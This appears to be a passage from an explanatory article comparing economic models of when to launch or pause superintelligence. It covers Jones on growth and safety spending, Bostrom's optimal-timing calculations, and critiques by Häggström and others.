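Longer lives are an exception to this caution, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose AI halved everyone's yearly chance of dying, which would extend a remaining life of 40 years to 80. If every year counts equally, people gain on average at any extinction risk below 50 per cent. If they discount each future year by 3 per cent, the limit is about 23 per cent, far above the 4 per cent in the table. For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, the loss from delaying AI therefore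 depends much more on AI's effect on health than on its effect on income.

Jones's model does not include safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time, so pausing AI achieves nothing in the model. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to decisions about pausing. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in his code, which had sometimes settled on a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall. With the mistake corrected, the best plan includes a pause under some assumptions.

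### What a smaller risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by staying away from shops and workplaces. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. In a slowdown, people would also give up output for safety, so the comparison is relevant to pauses as well as research budgets.

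His reasoning from the value of life goes as follows:

1. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules.
2. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.
3. If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, people could reasonably pay about 5 per cent of GDP each year to avoid it.
4. Money may remove only part of the danger, so the right amount also depends on how well the spending works.

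In the main version of Jones's model, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent. Jones also drew the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other values at random many times. The best level of spending averaged over 8 per cent of GDP, and in most cases it was at least 1 per cent. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1 per cent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. By DT Next's comparison, actual spending is 0.03 per cent of what Jones thinks could be justified.

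The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With the other values unchanged, the best level of spending under his formula is zero if the risk is below about 0.24 per cent, or if the risk is 1 per cent and a whole year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the part that safety work can affect. Nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys, so a country could be on either side of these thresholds without knowing it.

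If a life is valued at $10 million, a six-month delay would be worth its cost under Penn Wharton's cautious forecast if it lowered everyone's chance of death by 0.017 percentage points. In the fast-growing economy of *AI 2040*, a delay would need to lower that chance by about 0.26 points for each year it lasted. People who expect more from AI should therefore require a larger reduction in risk to accept a delay, but the required reduction is still small compared with the risks that many experts report. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

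All these figures leave out people not yet born. Klement reports in *preventing the terminator scenario* that Jones's 15.8 per cent rises to 29.5 per cent when the model gives some weight to future generations.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) measures outcomes in years of life instead of money. The paper surprised many of his readers because he is best known for arguing that preventing human extinction should be a priority. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by six months would result in about 31 million deaths.

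Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing and give everyone the same chance of dying each year as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

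Now let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. People alive today have a longer life expectancy with the launch than without it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

Discounting lowers the first limit a great deal. If each future year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, a remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years about 33, so the limit falls to 44 per cent. Bostrom's result therefore holds only if people care about the year 3000 nearly as much as about next year, or if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer.

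A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that an average comes out the same whether there is a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies or a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. Most of us would find it monstrous to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, even though that would at least leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. He also said that the 97 per cent figure concerns only whether life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk acceptable could badly mislead people.

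### How long to wait

The threshold compares launching now with never launching. A government could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Let m be a person's chance of dying in a year without superintelligence, P the chance that a launch kills everyone, and k the rate at which safety research lowers P. Each further year of waiting has two effects:

- A share m of people die who would have survived a successful launch. The launch succeeds with probability 1 − P, so waiting costs m(1 − P).
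- The risk falls by kP.

Waiting helps as long as kP is larger than m(1 − P), so the best moment to launch is when

P = m/(m + k)

Bostrom's 40 years correspond to m = 0.025. If k is 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.125, or 20 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes ln(2.5)/0.1, or about nine years. By then, about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died.

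This simple rule ignores the value of the years people live while waiting. Bostrom includes it by subtracting the death rate after a successful launch, m₁, so that P = (m − m₁)/(m + k). In his example, the risk falls by a tenth each year, so k is about 0.105 and the optimal delay is 9.4 years. The simple rule gives 9.1 years, so it works well when superintelligence would extend life enormously.

The table gives his best waiting times for other cases. His published table has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a reader found that his formula gives 31.4.

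| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In this model, the longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very fast, most of the work is done soon, so a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and people may as well launch while they are alive to benefit. Very slow safety progress is therefore a reason to launch early, which seems perverse to anyone who also cares about people born later.

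The length of the wait depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If lives after superintelligence lasted for ever, the wait in the nine-year example would shorten only from 9.4 years to 9.1. But if superintelligence added 20 years of life, the wait would grow to 19.5 years. With the same 20 extra years and a starting risk of 20 per cent, it would grow from eight months to nearly 11 years. The case for a short wait therefore depends on superintelligence stopping ageing almost completely and soon, which no one can yet test.

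Bostrom's death rate also makes waiting look more deadly than it is. He uses a constant 2.5 per cent a year, which means 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. But he also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. His rate gets the average length of life right, but it moves many deaths from people's old age into the next few years. If the death rate m is 0.008, the wait under the simple rule lasts until the risk is about 7 per cent, which takes 19 years instead of nine. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait in this example is probably between nine and 19 years.

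Bostrom then added discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and the idea that people care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and the risk starts at 50 per cent.

| Added assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
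| Life is twice as good after the launch | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

These choices change the wait by only a few years if safety research makes moderate progress, but if progress is slow, the wait can range from zero to almost three decades depending on them. The choices are largely matters of taste that no experiment could settle.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

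Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before anyone can build superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how far their findings will carry over. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, researchers can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, a finished system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, to about 35 per cent, and then by a quarter over the next year, to 26 per cent. After that it falls by only 5 per cent a year, so five more years would bring it to about 20 per cent. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 per cent. The simple rule gives the same answer. Under it, launching is best at that rate if the risk is below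 about 33 per cent, and the risk is already down to 26 per cent.

Bostrom also considers how fast developers should move before the pause. Suppose they are ten years from a finished system, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and safety research in the meantime lowers it by 5 per cent a year. If they could skip those ten years, his model favours doing so and then pausing for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comparing development to a ship that should cross the sea quickly and then dock with care.

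The advice to hurry is less secure than the advice to pause, because it depends on the assumed death rate. Launching without the ten-year delay raises the risk of catastrophe from about 16 per cent to 26 per cent. At Bostrom's death rate, 22 per cent of people would die during the delay, so hurrying would leave 74 per cent of today's population alive after the launch, compared with 66 per cent for waiting. At the world's present death rate, only about 8 per cent would die during the delay, and waiting would leave about 78 per cent alive, more than hurrying would. Someone who discounts the future heavily might still want to hurry, because she would get the better life ten years sooner.

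AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late, but it would slow earlier development too. Gan's simulations suggest that a late pause may not always be possible when a rival is racing. Bostrom recognises this difficulty, since the pause he finds most attractive is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead.

He also models safety tests. In this version nobody knows the true risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by a fifth. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. The tests help only if the people in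 charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real pause could go wrong that these calculations leave out. Governments might pause too early and find that nobody will agree to a second pause when it matters. Development might move to military programmes or less careful countries. Progress might be explosive when the pause ends, as Kokotajlo also fears, or a temporary pause might become permanent. For these reasons, Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

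### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out nearly everyone who stands to lose, because extinction would also prevent the lives of all later generations. Bostrom himself showed in earlier work that if those lives count, even a very long delay can be right when it makes extinction less likely. Häggström doesn't accept that Bostrom can leave this to a later paper, since policymakers may act on the one he has published.

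Bostrom answered similar criticism from readers by saying he does not claim that only the interests of existing people matter. He thinks those interests are one part of a reasonable view and worth studying separately. He also thinks governments come closer to serving only living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive today. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

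A small amount of concern for future generations can lengthen the best wait from months to years. One reader took the case of a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, for which Bostrom's best wait is eight months. The reader then supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy, reducing it from about 1,120 years to 1,008, for the sake of later generations. The launch would then come after 11 years, when the risk is about 6 per cent, compared with 19 per cent after eight months. The quarter of the population that dies during the wait in Bostrom's model would bear most of the sacrifice.

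Häggström also argues that most people don't want the bargain. He expects the average person would think it mad to ask whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He believes nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told another critic that he was analysing the consequences for whoever makes the decision, as a doctor might for a patient, but a patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life.

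### Who gains, and what medicine could do alone

The best launch date also varies among living people. Under the simple rule, with k at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, someone with ten years left should want the launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12.5 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would therefore launch sooner.

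Bostrom rejects the view that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so later years add little. That view favours the young and a longer wait. One reason he rejects it is a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

In his argument for the poor, Bostrom assumes that they would get the treatments. A reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got them. If they lived 1,400 years and everyone else lived 40, the average would rise by less than five hours, and the launch would lengthen average life only if its risk of catastrophe were below about one in 80,000. This case is extreme, but it shows that a 97 per cent threshold depends on cheap treatment for everyone as well as successful research. Bostrom discusses how the right launch date varies between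 people but leaves out most questions about sharing the benefits.

Medicine could also advance without superintelligence. If it cut death rates by 90 per cent, the nine-year wait under the simple rule would grow to about 30 years. Bostrom accepts this and calculates that if death rates fell that much within five years, a 50-year delay would result in about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years at current rates. With lower death rates and a low discount rate, the best pause in the scenario above grows from 1.3 years to almost 15.

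One critic pointed out that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely advances in longevity medicine are, and in his main tables he in effect sets their chance at zero. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far and that new treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. He agreed that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. It is also a reason to restrict only the most dangerous systems and leave medical AI alone, since patients would then lose less by waiting.

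### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The models so far assume that safety improves at a given rate. Economists who study the adoption of new technology disagree about how society learns about its harms. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that slow adoption can be best when a technology brings large benefits and large harms, some of them irreversible. In their account, society learns about the harms as time passes, so it gains from keeping its options open. Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, describes a debate among economists that centred on Jones's spending estimate. Gans's own work on adoption assumes that people discover many harms only by using a technology, which favours using it sooner.

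Suppose an AI tool would be worth $100 million a year to a country's hospitals but has a one-in-ten chance of doing $2 billion of permanent damage once they all rely on it. If laboratory studies will reveal the problem within a year, waiting costs $100 million and avoids $200 million in expected damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman's advice is right. If only use can reveal it, the hospitals give up $100 million by waiting a year and learn nothing about the risk.

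They could instead try the tool in one of the 20 hospitals. The expected damage would be $10 million, and the other 19 would soon know whether to adopt it. If the hospitals could also undo the full damage for $200 million, the expected loss from adopting everywhere would be only $20 million, and it would make sense to start immediately.

Both kinds of learning are possible for ordinary harms, such as bad advice or lost jobs, and a pause in training that leaves existing models in use would keep some of each. Learning from use is impossible for a catastrophe that nobody survives. Bostrom's late pause is meant to provide some of the benefit of learning from use safely, by letting researchers study the finished system before its release.

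The models reach different recommendations largely because each leaves out something that another one counts.

| Model | What it counts | What it leaves out | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Extra consumption, yearly extinction risk and, in one version, longer lives | Safety research that lowers the risk over time | Little risk for wealth alone if γ is 2 or more, but much more for longer lives |
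| Jones on spending | The lives of people alive today and how well safety spending works | The choice of how fast to build AI and, in the main case, future generations | At least 1% of GDP a year in most cases |
| Bostrom on waiting | Years of life, deaths during the wait and falling risk | Future generations, unequal access and rivals | No wait at low risk, and usually less than ten years otherwise |
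| Bostrom on a late pause | The same, plus discounting, quality of life and faster safety research on a finished system | The same, plus the likelihood of medical progress without superintelligence | Fast development, then a pause of months or a few years |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Benefits, partly irreversible harms and learning over time | Harms that only use can reveal | Slow adoption |
| Gans | Benefits, harms and learning from use | Disasters that nobody survives to learn from | Faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it |
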